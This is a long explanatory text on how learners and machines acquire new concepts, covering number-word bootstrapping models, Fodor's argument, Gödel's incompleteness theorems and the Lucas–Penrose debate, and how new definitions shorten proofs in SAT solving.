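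Some critics of bootstrapping, including the psychologist Lance Rips, object that it assumes what it is supposed to explain. To infer that the next word means one more object, the child must already be able to think of "one more than n" for any n. Otherwise the child might infer that the words start again after ten, with "eleven" meaning one. Carey concedes part of this. Nobody knows how much logic infants have, and if they have enough to express arithmetic, she would withdraw her claim that bootstrapping increases expressive power. She would keep her account of how children come to understand counting. The evidence supports that account better than it supports her answer to Fodor.

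### A program that learns to count

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, accept Confirmation and Construction but reject Atomism. Their model learns number words by testing hypotheses, each a short program built from 15 primitives.

| Type | Primitives |
|---|---|
| Tests on a set | Has exactly one member; exactly two; exactly three |
| Operations on sets | Difference; union; intersection; selecting one member |
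| Logic | And; or; not; if |
| Operations on the list of number words | Next word; previous word; whether two words are the same |
| Recursion | Applying the current hypothesis to another set |

Each training example pairs a set of one to ten objects with a number word. Each word occurs about as often as it does in recorded speech to children aged 20 to 40 months, and a quarter of the examples use a randomly chosen word. The program prefers hypotheses that are short and fit the data, and it penalises recursion.

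With little data, the best hypothesis gives a meaning only to "one". As data accumulate, "two" and "three" follow, and then the program jumps to a rule that covers the whole list. If the set has one member, the rule returns "one". Otherwise it removes a member, finds the word for what remains, and returns the next word. Given three ducks, the rule removes two, returns "one" for the last duck, and moves two words along the list to "three". After 200 pairs, this rule was the most probable hypothesis.

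The primitives don't force this result. When the researchers supplied data in which the words started again after "five", the program learned that system instead. The program also explains the order of the stages, since the smaller numbers are much more common in speech and have simple definitions. It doesn't explain when the jump comes, because that depends on the penalty for recursion, which the researchers set. With no penalty the program jumps soon after learning "one", and with a very large penalty it stays at "four" for a long time.

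Carey denies that this is bootstrapping, because the program has the logic it needs from the start and what it has learned about "one" and "two" plays no part in learning the later words. Das, Cheyette and colleagues, in *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend*, cite an experiment that supports her second point, in which extra practice counting small sets helped children make the jump sooner. In the 2012 model, such practice shouldn't help children who already know "three", because they can explain those data without the general rule. Das and colleagues model the jump as the invention of a new type of object, prompted by the analogy between words and sets. But their program chooses from 75 candidate systems that include the one children end up with, so it shows how an analogy could guide a learner to the right system, but not how the learner could construct that system.

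Piantadosi and colleagues answer Fodor that new concepts come from combining primitives. If thinking is computation, a program built from suitable primitives could express even the concept of a bureaucrat, and a learner could in principle find that program. Nobody has written it, so the claim is only about what is possible.

### What a language can express and what a learner can reach

Fodor's argument conflates what a language can express in principle with what a learner can reach with limited time and data. The two differ in a universal programming language, which can express every computable function with a small, fixed set of operations. Most ordinary programming languages are universal if the computer has enough memory.

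If a learner's inner language is universal, Fodor's conclusion is correct for computable concepts: she can't learn one that her language couldn't already express, because it can express them all. But we can infer almost nothing from this about what she will ever think. There are 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) strings of 300 bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and 300 bits is less than 40 characters of ordinary text. A search through all programs would eventually reach every one of these strings, but it would take longer than any learner has.

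Adding a definition to such a language affects only reach, as with colour on the chessboard. The 2012 model's test for sets of exactly two is also redundant, because a set has two members if removing one leaves a set of one. Yet Piantadosi and colleagues report from informal trials that removing the tests for two and three makes the program discover the counting rule earlier, since the competing hypotheses become longer. Reach also depends on the search procedure. The researchers had to direct the search towards certain recursive definitions before the program found the system that restarts after "five", although its primitives could already express that system. Cao and Yang's feasibility condition measures this kind of gain, since it requires a useful primitive to bring some tasks within reach that were previously out of reach.

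The same distinction settles much of the dispute between Carey and Rey. Rey says that people "possess" every concept they could eventually use, and that a concept is "manifest" when they can use it now. In his view, bootstrapping makes possessed concepts manifest but creates no new ones. Carey calls this notion of possession "unproblematic, but empty". She is right, at least for a universal language, in which an infant and a professor of mathematics possess the same computable concepts.

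Learners still have one limit, which is that a program can only compute from its inputs. If two things produce identical inputs, no definition can distinguish them. New experience or a new instrument can therefore provide information that thinking cannot, as in the kangaroo example.

AI systems that can write and run code already have a universal language, so Fodor's argument doesn't show that any computable concept is beyond them. The argument does lend some support to Roitblat's complaint that people supply the representations. Every learner needs some initial primitives and a way of searching their combinations, and these largely determine which concepts it finds in the time available.

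### Adding a dimension where the old ones fail

A learner with a limited budget needs some guide to which new concepts are worth trying. Amornbunchornvej (2025), in *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry*, proposes using the errors that its present concepts leave behind. In his model, experiences are vectors, and the learner's concepts span a subspace C. The part of an experience that C can't represent is its residual. A set of concepts S has the cost

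L(S) = Σ ℓ(squared length of each residual) + λ × (number of dimensions of S),

where ℓ never decreases as the error grows and λ is the price of a dimension. The learner adds dimensions only if this lowers the total cost.

For example, suppose the learner represents only the horizontal direction and experiences the vectors (3, 4) and (1, 2). The residuals are (0, 4) and (0, 2). If ℓ is the squared error, adding the vertical direction removes an error of 16 + 4 = 20, so it is worth adding if λ is below 20.

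Amornbunchornvej proves that a new direction at right angles to all the residuals is never worth adding. He also proves, under an assumption about which extensions are allowed, that any extension worth accepting can be replaced by one that lies within the span of the residuals and carries no greater penalty. With squared error, the best single direction is the one along which the residuals are largest overall, known as the first principal component. He further shows that the number of new dimensions is limited, but this follows directly from a limit he imposes on the allowed extensions.

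The theorem doesn't answer Fodor's argument, because the model places all experiences in a larger space that is fixed from the start, and every "new" dimension is a direction in that space. The model describes when a learner should begin to use a distinction already present in its data.

The paper also applies the model to imagination, scientific revolutions and language models, but these applications are interpretation. Amornbunchornvej says that he isn't describing human cognition or claiming that language models work this way, and he lists predictions without testing them. Oddly, the account of imagination implies that a learner could acquire a new concept by repeatedly imagining one anomaly. In one of his examples, a single experience leaves an error of 4, too small to justify a new dimension. If the learner imagines the same experience twice more, the error rises to 12 and the dimension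 becomes acceptable.

The model also predicts that a learner stops adding concepts once its existing ones fit the data perfectly. The mutilated chessboard is a counterexample. A solver who knows the row and column of every square can represent every arrangement of dominoes without error, so the model would never add colour. Colour is useful because it shortens the search for a proof, but the model doesn't count the length of that search.

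## Do Gödel's theorems stop a machine from stepping outside its own framework?

Gödel's theorems are about what a formal system can prove, whereas Fodor's argument was about what a learner can express. A formal system can express the sentences that Gödel's theorems show it cannot prove. The theorems don't support the conclusion, drawn by some philosophers, that a machine is confined to its axioms while a person can go beyond them. They also don't support the stronger claim, in a preprint from September 2026, that no finite system can even come up with the theorem that describes its limits.

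### The two theorems

The first incompleteness theorem states that if a formal system F is consistent and contains a modest amount of arithmetic, then F's language has a sentence that F can neither prove nor refute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, it is enough for F to contain Robinson arithmetic, a set of seven axioms about zero, adding one, addition and multiplication. These axioms are too weak to prove that x + y = y + x for all numbers. The theorem also requires that a machine can check F's proofs, which is true of any formal system. Without this condition, we could take every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom, and the resulting system would prove or refute every sentence of arithmetic.

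The second theorem concerns Con(F), a sentence of arithmetic that expresses the consistency of F. If F is consistent and contains slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem requires, F does not prove Con(F). Peano arithmetic, which adds the principle of mathematical induction to Robinson's axioms, contains enough arithmetic for both theorems.

Some well-known theories fall outside these conditions. Alfred Tarski showed that elementary Euclidean geometry is complete, and the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete too. Any sentence that F leaves open can be proved in some other system, if only one that takes it as an axiom, so Gödel did not find a truth that nobody could ever prove. For example, ordinary set theory proves the consistency of Peano arithmetic.

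### How the proof works

Gödel began by turning formulas into numbers. In *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?*, Oberhoff (2024) describes this as just a change of script. If we assign the digits 1, 2 and 3 to the symbols 0, S (for "the next number after") and =, the formula S0=S0 becomes the number 21321. With one more digit to separate lines, a whole proof becomes a single number.

A proof checker confirms that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines. Gödel used 46 definitions to describe such a checker in terms of numbers, where a programmer today would write a few lines of code. The result was an arithmetical formula that holds for two numbers exactly when the first codes an F-proof of the formula that the second codes. F can verify any particular case by calculation.

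He then constructed a sentence about its own provability. Let A(x) be the formula "no number codes a proof in F of the sentence you get by putting x in place of the variable in formula number x". A(x) has a code number too, m. Putting m in place of x gives the sentence A(m), usually called G. It means that F has no proof of the sentence you get by putting m in place of the variable in formula number m. Since formula number m is A(x), that sentence is A(m), which is G itself. So G is true exactly when F does not prove G, and F can prove this equivalence.

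Suppose F proved G. The proof would have a code number, so F could prove by calculation that this number codes a proof of G, and therefore that G is provable. By the equivalence, F would then also prove the negation of G, and would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore doesn't prove G, which means G is true. F doesn't refute G either, as long as it never wrongly proves that a number with some checkable property exists. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence that F can neither prove nor refute if F is merely consistent.

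The second theorem follows quickly from the first. The argument that a consistent F doesn't prove G is elementary enough to formalize in F, so F proves Con(F) → G. If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G, which a consistent F can't do.

Whether F can prove its own consistency depends on how Con(F) is worded. Rosser used an altered notion of provability, which counts a proof only if no proof of the sentence's negation has a smaller code number. If F is consistent, the same sentences are provable in this sense as in the usual one, yet F can prove that no contradiction is provable in the altered sense.

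### Can a system prove its own limits?

F also proves the converse, G → Con(F), so within F the two sentences are interchangeable. If we replace G by Con(F) in the equivalence that defines G, we get another theorem of F:

Con(F) → F does not prove Con(F).

Peano arithmetic therefore proves a theorem about its own limits, namely that if it is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

In the preprint *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, Buono (2026) claims that a machine can't step outside its own framework. Buono defines a finite syntactic system as a finite stock of variables, function symbols, rewriting rules and starting expressions, and counts language models, proof checkers and firewalls as examples. Buono argues that any such system, if consistent and expressive enough, can't originate the theorem that asserts its own limits, though it could understand that theorem if someone supplied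 it.

Buono's simplest argument starts from expressions that no rule can change. Finitely many rules have finitely many patterns, so some expression matches none of them. Buono calls this fact a "limit proposition" and holds that the system cannot derive it, because its rules act on expressions and not on the rules themselves. But Gödel's coding, which Buono also uses, turns rules into expressions. Whether a given expression matches any pattern on a finite list can be checked mechanically, and a system containing Robinson arithmetic can prove the result of any mechanical check. It can therefore prove that a particular expression matches none of the patterns, and the limit proposition follows immediately.

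Two other steps also fail. Buono says that derivability is decidable because a program can list all derivations. Every derivable sentence will eventually appear in such a list, but a sentence's absence so far doesn't show that it is underivable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the proof that no consistent system containing Robinson arithmetic is decidable. Buono also argues that a system containing a description of itself would need infinitely many levels. But a finite program can print its own source code, and the preprint relies on this kind of construction to obtain its self-referential sentence.

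Gödel's own theorem, which Buono mentions as an alternative route to the result, still stands. It shows that a consistent F cannot prove G, but a program can still write G down, because a mechanical procedure constructs G from a specification of F. A program can also check a proof of the general theorem. Natarajan Shankar had a computer verify a proof of the first incompleteness theorem in the 1980s, and Lawrence Paulson did the same for both theorems in 2013.

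People planned those proofs, so they don't show that a machine would have thought of them. But a program that listed every theorem of Peano arithmetic would eventually print the conditional above, even if its input contained nothing about limits. It would have no way to pick out this theorem from the millions of trivial ones around it. That weakness comes from how the program searches and has nothing to do with Gödel's theorems.

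Buono concedes in the preprint that practical language models probably don't meet the expressiveness condition, and so relies on combining a model with a proof checker. Buono also grants that people are subject to the same limit, so even if the argument worked, it would not show a difference between people and machines.

### Lucas's argument

The philosopher J. R. Lucas did claim a difference. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, argues as follows:

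1. A machine is a concrete instance of a formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a sentence, its Gödel sentence, that it cannot produce as true.
3. We can see that this sentence is true.
4. So no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

If Lucas is right, nobody could build a computer with all the cognitive abilities of a human being, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* points out. He allowed that people might one day make something out of silicon with a mind of its own, but he would not have called it a machine. Turing's theorem about machines is easier to prove and applies more directly, but Lucas explains in *Minds, Machines and Gödel: a Retrospect* (2003) that he used Gödel's because it raises the question of truth: we can recognise that the sentence the machine cannot prove is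 true.

Hilary Putnam had answered an earlier version of the argument in 1960. We can see that if F is consistent, then G is true, but F proves that conditional too. To do better than F, we would have to know that F is consistent, and for a complicated system we usually don't. Even experts misjudge consistency. In 1932 the logician Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel that the incompleteness theorems would not apply to a system Church had devised, and Stephen Kleene and Rosser later proved that the system was inconsistent.

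Paul Benacerraf raised a different difficulty in 1967. To construct my own Gödel sentence, I need to know which program I am. The known facts are consistent with my being a machine that cannot find this out. Lucas can beat a machine if he is given its specification and knows it to be consistent, but if his own brain runs a program, he has not been given the specification of that program.

People also have sentences they can't consistently assert. C. H. Whiteley's 1962 example was "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but nobody concludes that Lucas has an inferior kind of mind.

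Gödel was more careful than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture he concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or some problems about whole-number solutions of equations are absolutely unsolvable. He believed the first, because he thought human reason would be irrational if it asked questions it could never answer. But he acknowledged that his theorems leave both possibilities open.

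### Penrose's version

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), the physicist Roger Penrose offered an argument that doesn't begin by inspecting a machine and seeing that it is consistent:

1. Suppose that F captures all the methods by which I can establish mathematical truths.
2. I know that my methods are sound, meaning that they establish only truths.
3. Let F′ be F together with the assumption that I am F. Under that assumption F′ is sound, so its Gödel sentence is true.
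4. I have now established this sentence using only my own methods and the assumption that I am F. So F′ proves it, which Gödel's theorem rules out.
5. Therefore I am not F.

David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the second premise, certainty of one's own soundness, causes the contradiction by itself. Given modest assumptions about how a reasoner thinks about its own beliefs, anyone who can do arithmetic and is certain that their reasoning is sound runs into a contradiction, whether or not they are a machine. For a formal system, this is the second incompleteness theorem, since a system that proved its own soundness would also prove its consistency. The sensible response is to give up the certainty, and without it Penrose's conclusion doesn't follow.

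Grigoryan (2026) adds in his lecture notes, *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI*, that people recognise a system's Gödel sentence only if they can describe the system from outside. A machine that can represent several formal systems can likewise recognise the Gödel sentences of those weaker than its own. Penrose also drew a milder conclusion, that mathematicians don't use an algorithm they could know to be sound. Benacerraf could accept this, because mathematicians might still use an algorithm they cannot identify.

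### A program can take the step too

If we do know that F is consistent, adding G as an axiom takes us beyond F, and a program can work out which sentence to add. The logician Emil Post studied the general case in 1944, and logicians later called the sets he had found "productive". A set is productive if there is a program that can take any mechanical list of its members and compute a member missing from the list.

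The true sentences of arithmetic form a productive set. Given a program that lists only truths, we can construct a sentence that is true exactly when it is not on the list. If it were on the list, it would be false, but the list contains only truths, so the sentence must be missing and therefore true. Post called a closely related kind of set "creative" and concluded that mathematical thinking must remain essentially creative, yet a single fixed program can construct the missing sentence for any program that lists only truths.

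The program has the same weakness as Lucas. If the list contains a falsehood, the sentence the program returns may be false too, and in general the program cannot detect this.

Turing had already questioned Lucas's first premise in a lecture in London in 1947. He argued that the theorems limit a machine that never makes mistakes, but not how intelligent a machine could be if it is allowed to make them. A program could assert every sentence of the form "all numbers have property P", where P is something it can check for each number, and retract a sentence when it finds a counterexample. In the long run it will be right about every such sentence, including G and Con(F) for every F, since they have this form. But it can never rule out having to retract a sentence it still asserts.

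Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to the full set of sentences this program asserts, because some of them are false. Nor does it apply to the set of sentences the program never retracts, because no machine can list exactly those. Mathematicians rely on the consistency of set theory in much the same way, because they have found no contradiction.

A language model's text can also contain mistakes, contradictions and good guesses, so it is not a list of proved theorems, even though the computer runs its program reliably. When developers connect the model to a proof checker, Gödel's theorems limit what the checker accepts, but the model can still propose a new axiom. Someone or something must then judge that axiom by a standard other than the checker's.

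Copeland, in *The Mathematical Objection*, quotes a letter to the mathematician Max Newman in which Turing says that mathematicians hit on a proof and then check that it is right. Turing took incompleteness to mean that they need many methods of checking. He told Newman that he had something like this in mind when he wrote about "ordinal logics", a series of systems in which each includes more than the one before.

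### Adding the consistency statement again and again

Lucas foresaw that someone might give the machine an operator for adding Gödel sentences. He answered that the enlarged machine would still be a formal system, with another Gödel sentence that the mind could see to be true. To find out where this exchange leads, we have to continue it past every finite number of steps.

Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. T₁ adds the axiom Con(T₀), T₂ adds Con(T₁), and so on. T_ω combines the axioms of all these systems, where ω is the first infinite ordinal. Ordinals number the positions in an ordering that can continue after an endless series, so ω comes after every whole number and ω + 1 comes next. T_ω is still a formal system and doesn't prove Con(T_ω), which T_ω+1 adds as an axiom.

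To express Con(T_ω) in arithmetic, we need a program that lists the systems that went into T_ω, and many different programs list the same systems. In 1939 Turing used this freedom to choose the program to prove that every true sentence of the form "all numbers have the checkable property P" has a proof in some version of T_ω+1.

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has this form. Suppose it is true, and suppose a program lists T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, testing one more even number at each step. If the program ever finds a counterexample, it lists T_ω+1 itself as the next system. Peano arithmetic can prove that T_ω would then contain T_ω+1, so it would prove its own consistency and, by the second incompleteness theorem, be inconsistent. But T_ω+1 has the consistency of T_ω as an axiom, so it proves that no counterexample exists.

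This doesn't help anyone settle Goldbach's conjecture. The program describes a proper sequence of systems only if the conjecture is true. If it is false, the sequence loops back on itself and the resulting system is inconsistent. So to trust the proof, we must already know that the conjecture is true. Turing thought mathematicians needed what he called intuition to recognise that a description really does describe an ordinal.

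In 1962, Solomon Feferman extended Turing's theorem by replacing the consistency statements with reflection principles, which are axioms to the effect that whatever the previous system proves is true. Every true sentence of arithmetic, however complicated, then has a proof in one of the systems. This result also depends on choosing the right descriptions. In the same year, Feferman and Clifford Spector showed that a sequence of systems can run through all the computable ordinals and still fail to prove some truths as simple in form as Goldbach's conjecture.

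### Running out of names

An ordinal is computable if a program can decide, for any two positions in some ordering of that length, which comes first. No single mechanical scheme names all the computable ordinals, so a machine cannot rely on one to keep adding axioms for as long as any remain to add. Suppose a program printed descriptions of computable orderings, all of them genuine, and its list included every computable ordinal. Laying these orderings end to end and adding one more position after all of them would give a computable ordering longer than any on the list, so the list would be incomplete.

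In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter used this result of Church and Kleene against Lucas. Ordinals such as ω + 1 and ω + 2 follow an obvious pattern. Reaching ω × ω takes a new pattern, and reaching ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, takes yet another. No rule generates all such patterns, so a machine that adds Gödel sentences by rule will eventually face a system it can't handle. Hofstadter argued that people will too, because each further step needs a new and more intricate way of naming ordinals, and at some point a person can no longer construct the next Gödel sentence.

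The theorem about names covers only mechanical schemes, so it doesn't prove that people run out of names. Hofstadter assumed they do, and thought only a mystic would deny it. His reply still exposes a gap in Lucas's argument. To win every round, Lucas would have to recognise computable ordinals in a way that no program can. His argument was supposed to prove that people have abilities of this kind, so it can't assume that they do. He could answer that he only has to beat one machine at a time. But for each machine he must know that the ordinals built into it are genuine, and the Goldbach example shows how hard that can be.

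A new way of naming ordinals is also a new primitive, and it can greatly affect what mathematicians prove. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic using induction along the ordinals up to ε₀. The second incompleteness theorem implies that Peano arithmetic cannot prove that this induction is valid.

### Gödel's note of 1972

Gödel suspected that people can keep adding new concepts in a way that machines can't. Hodges (1998), in *Turing's philosophical error?*, reports that Gödel praised Turing's work on computation but spent much of his career looking for gaps in the argument. Earlier, when Church and Turing showed that no machine can decide which formulas of predicate logic are valid, Gödel had drawn the stronger conclusion that a machine will never be able to replace the human mind. The philosopher Wilfried Sieg finds such formulations "overly dramatic", and nobody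 has shown that people can decide every formula either.

The 1972 note makes a more cautious argument. Turing's analysis of computation assumed that a person computing can be in only finitely many distinguishable states of mind. Gödel objected that "mind, in its use, is not static, but constantly developing". He argued that people come to understand abstract terms more precisely by using them, and keep adding new ones. The number of terms might be finite at any stage but could grow without limit. His example was set theory, in which mathematicians have adopted stronger and stronger axioms about the existence of infinite sets. He admitted that nobody yet understood this process well enough to turn it into a definite procedure.

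This is the closest Gödel came to the view that creating representations separates people from machines. The incompleteness theorems show that any fixed set of axioms leaves some truths unprovable. Gödel's note is about how people enlarge the set, and the claim that machines cannot do the same needs separate evidence.

One reply is that Gödel misread Turing, whose 1936 analysis concerned a person carrying out a fixed routine with pencil and paper. Turing deliberately left out the development of new concepts, so the omission was not an error.

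Even if the number of mental states does grow without limit, that growth alone doesn't let the mind do anything a machine can't. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape, and a program that stores each new definition can use it in later work. If the mind moves from one set of concepts to the next by a computable rule, one machine could follow the same rule from the beginning. Otherwise, the mind may be able to do something that no isolated machine can, but the note offers no evidence of this.

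Mathematicians, though, develop their concepts by learning from teachers, colleagues and failed attempts, and a machine could learn from the same sources. What it came to accept would then depend on more than its initial program. Turing himself proposed building machines that learn. Such a machine could move from one system to a more inclusive one, as in his ordinal logics, but it would sometimes choose badly.

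Whether present AI systems can do this is a factual question that logic alone cannot settle. Benson-Tilsen's answer is that language models have fixed, partial concepts, but evidence about what the models produce could show that he is wrong. A system that did adopt a stronger axiom would gain new theorems and, as Gödel announced in 1936, could also gain far shorter proofs of theorems it could already prove.

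## How much can a new definition or axiom shorten a proof?

Finding a proof takes at least as much work as writing it down, so the length of the shortest proof sets a minimum on the work of finding one. Logicians have worked out how far a new definition, rule or axiom can lower this minimum.

### Resolution and extended resolution

We can state many problems, including the domino puzzle, with variables that are either true or false and a list of clauses. A clause offers several alternatives, at least one of which must hold. Programs called SAT solvers look for values that satisfy every clause. When no such values exist, they can prove it with a rule called resolution. Take these two clauses:

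- p or q
- not p or r

Resolution derives "q or r" from the clauses "p or q" and "not p or r". If p is true, the second clause requires r, and if p is false, the first requires q. A solver that derives both "p" and "not p" can resolve them into the empty clause, which has no alternatives. Nothing satisfies the empty clause, so the original clauses cannot all be true.

Extended resolution adds one more rule, which lets the prover define a new variable x in terms of old ones, for example as "a and b". Three clauses express this definition: "not x or a", "not x or b", and "x or not a or not b". The prover can repeat this step to name any combination of the original variables. Haberlandt, Green and Heule (2023) point out in *Effective Auxiliary Variables via Structured Reencoding* that the rule offers no guidance on which definitions to choose.

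### Eleven pigeons in ten holes

According to the pigeonhole principle, n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. Let the variable P(i, j) mean that pigeon i sits in hole j. One clause per pigeon requires it to sit in some hole, and further clauses forbid any two pigeons from sharing a hole. For 11 pigeons and 10 holes, this takes 110 variables and 561 clauses.

In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the shortest resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle grows exponentially with n. Nordström and de Rezende (2023) present this result in *Lecture 20* of a course on complexity. Stephen Cook had shown in 1976 that extended resolution allows much shorter proofs, with a length on the order of n⁴ according to Grosof, Zhang and Heule (2022). Their own proofs, in *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle*, reduce this to n³ and, like Cook's, use definitions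 devised by hand.

Cook's idea is to turn a seating of n + 1 pigeons in n holes into a seating of n pigeons in n − 1 holes. Remove the last pigeon and the last hole. If one of the remaining pigeons was in the last hole, move it to the hole that the removed pigeon has left. New variables describe the result, for i up to n and j up to n − 1:

Q(i, j) means: P(i, j), or both P(i, n) and P(n + 1, j).

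The prover must now derive the two kinds of clause for Q. Each remaining pigeon still has a hole, because a pigeon that was in hole n can take the hole of pigeon n + 1, and pigeon n + 1 cannot also have been in hole n. No two pigeons share a hole either. If Q put pigeons i and k both in hole j, then in the original seating i and k shared hole j, i and k shared hole n, or one of them shared hole j with pigeon n + 1. Repeating the reduction leads to two pigeons in one hole, an immediate contradiction.

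For ten holes, the reductions introduce 330 new variables. Each definition mentions three variables from the previous stage, so a last-stage variable written out in full would contain 3⁹, or 19,683, occurrences of the original variables. The names let the prover reuse each stage without writing it out again.

The proof can also be shortened without introducing new names. *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle* (Buss, 1987) gives proofs of polynomial length, which grows no faster than some fixed power of n. They use ordinary textbook logic, which has no rule for abbreviations but allows formulas more complicated than clauses. Hirsch's lecture notes *Boolean Satisfiability* (2026) give another short proof, using a system that reasons with inequalities between whole numbers. If true counts as 1 and false as 0, the variables for each pigeon add up to at least 1, so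 the total is at least n + 1. But the variables for each hole add up to at most 1, so the total is at most n, a contradiction. The length in Haken's bound therefore comes from restricting proofs to clauses in the original variables.

### The chessboard with and without new variables

In the 1960s, McCarthy conjectured that the mutilated chessboard would be hard for resolution. Dantchev and Riis (2001) confirmed this in *“Planar” tautologies, hard for Resolution*, proving that every resolution proof for a 2n × 2n board has length at least 2^(cn), for some positive constant c and all large enough n. This bound describes how proof length grows with n, so it is compatible with Stickel's program handling the ordinary 8 × 8 board in seconds.

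Dantchev and Riis treat a proof as a strategy in a game. An Adversary claims to have a covering, and a Prover asks whether there is a domino in a given position. The Prover may forget answers to save memory, and wins when the answers she still remembers violate a clause. Any resolution proof gives her a list that pairs each set of remembered answers with her next move. Dantchev and Riis designed an Adversary who answers partly at random and can always force the Prover to remember, at some moment, a number of answers proportional to n. Any particular set of that many answers is exponentially unlikely to come up, so a list that always wins must contain exponentially many sets.

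This growth limits solvers even on small boards. The 2018 SAT Competition included boards from 15 × 15 to 20 × 20, and no entrant solved either of the two largest within 5,000 seconds.

*Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* (Heule, Kiesl and Biere, 2019) then gave short proofs for boards of up to 50 × 50 without new variables. The proofs use a stronger rule, which allows a prover to add a clause that doesn't follow from the others, as long as the addition cannot make a solvable problem unsolvable. Two horizontal dominoes, one directly below the other, cover the same four squares as two vertical dominoes side by side. If any covering contains the horizontal pair, another covering contains the vertical pair instead, so the prover can forbid the horizontal pair everywhere. A horizontal domino on top of two vertical ones can also trade places with them, so the prover can forbid that pattern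 too. The replacements never lead back to an earlier arrangement, because each one either reduces the number of horizontal dominoes or moves one of them down. With both patterns forbidden, an ordinary SAT solver quickly rules out the remaining arrangements.

This is a new technique in an old representation. The variables still stand for single dominoes, and nothing in the proof corresponds to colour. Heule and colleagues noticed the argument while reading proofs that one of their programs had generated. These clauses stood out because they were so short. The program wasn't good at the puzzle, and they built a separate tool to produce the final proofs.

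In *Apply All, Prove Once*, Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026) instead used extended resolution with variables designed for the purpose. Each square has weight 1 or 2, depending on its colour. At each boundary between two columns, they add the weights of the left halves of the dominoes that cross it and take the remainder after division by 3. The two halves of a domino weigh 3 in total, which leaves no remainder. Because the first column lacks a corner, the remainder at its right edge must be 2. The remainder stays the same across every complete column, but the last column, which also lacks a corner, requires it to be 1. The new variables record these remainders, which reintroduces the colours as arithmetic.

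Bryant and colleagues also let a proof contain reusable lemmas. The prover shows once that a strip of several columns preserves the remainder, then applies this lemma to every strip.

| Board | Proof | Clauses | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | Kissat, a leading SAT solver | Over 65 million | The usual encoding |
| 20 × 20 | Heule and colleagues | 7,598 | Patterns to forbid |
| 50 × 50 | Heule and colleagues | 91,665 | Patterns to forbid |
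| 140 × 140 | Bryant and colleagues, without lemmas | About 1 million | Remainder variables |
| 384 × 384 | Bryant and colleagues, with lemmas | About 1 million | Remainder variables and lemmas |

The clause counts understate the advantage of the new variables, because one step under the stronger rule can replace many ordinary steps. When Heule and colleagues converted their 50 × 50 proof to the standard format that Bryant's team uses, it grew to almost 19 million steps. With lemmas, the proofs for boards of 380 × 380 and above are shorter than the list of clauses that defines the problem.

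### Programs that add their own variables

In these examples people chose the definitions, but SAT solvers now routinely add some themselves. The usual method, bounded variable addition, looks for a repeated pattern in the clauses. Suppose each of three variables implies each of three others, which takes nine clauses. With a new variable y, the program needs only six, because each of the first three variables can imply y and y can imply each of the last three. The program makes the change only if it removes more clauses than it adds, counting the new variable as one of the added clauses. This is close to Cao and Yang's compression condition, applied to a single problem.

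Haberlandt and colleagues found that a definition's usefulness depends on more than the space it saves. They tested the method on a puzzle about colouring a grid, in which squares of the same colour must be a certain distance apart. A solver needed 591 seconds for the original clauses. A single new variable reduced this to 106 seconds. When the researchers first shuffled the numbering of the variables, the program chose a different definition and the solver took 429 seconds, even though the reformulated problem was exactly the same size as before.

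When many definitions were equally economical, the program broke ties by variable number. In the original problem, the numbers ran across the grid from the top left to the bottom right. This numbering led the program to favour definitions that grouped neighbouring squares, so whoever chose it had unintentionally supplied part of the representation.

Structured bounded variable addition, the improved method that Haberlandt and colleagues propose, recovers the neighbourhoods from the clauses. It links two variables if they occur in the same clause, counts the paths of three links between them, and breaks ties in favour of variables with more such paths. On the shuffled puzzle, one variable chosen this way cut the time to 213 seconds, about half the old method's time after shuffling but still twice its time with the helpful numbering.

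In a simulated competition on 29,402 problems, a solver without added variables solved 21,602, the old method solved 22,140, and the structured method solved 22,173, even though the researchers had shuffled the problems it was given. Most of the gain therefore came from adding variables, whichever method was used. The structured method did particularly well on pigeonhole problems, which Haken proved hard, and solved some that no other version in the test could. A program can therefore find useful definitions for these problems.

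*Automated Reencoding Meets Graph Theory* (Przybocki, Subercaseaux and Heule, 2026) reports that a solver built around this method won the 2023 SAT Competition. Many entrants in 2024, including the winner, used some version of variable addition, and it is now part of the standard releases of two leading solvers, CaDiCaL and Kissat. These programs add variables before the search. *Extended Resolution Clause Learning via Dual Implication Points* (2024) describes a solver that also adds variables during the search, defining them based on the conflicts it encounters.

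Przybocki and colleagues also prove a limit on bounded variable addition. The direct way to require that at most one of 100 variables is true is to forbid every pair, which takes 4,950 clauses. The program can reduce this to 294 clauses (3n − 6 for n variables) but no further, whichever steps it chooses. People have designed an encoding that needs only slightly more than 2n clauses when n is large. The program cannot produce that encoding, however many variables it introduces, because it recognises only one kind of pattern.

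Its definitions have nevertheless been useful to people. In earlier work on colouring an infinite grid, Subercaseaux and Heule recognised that many of the program's new variables stood for clusters of neighbouring squares. They then built a better encoding by hand, using such clusters.

### Savings without a computable limit

A definition in extended resolution is only an abbreviation, and moving to a richer logic can shorten proofs much more. First-order logic allows general statements about objects, such as numbers. Second-order logic also allows them about sets of objects, third-order logic about sets of sets, and so on. In 1936 Gödel announced that for any computable function φ, however fast it grows, there are infinitely many theorems whose shortest proof at one level has more than φ(m) lines, where m is the number of lines in the shortest proof at the next level up.

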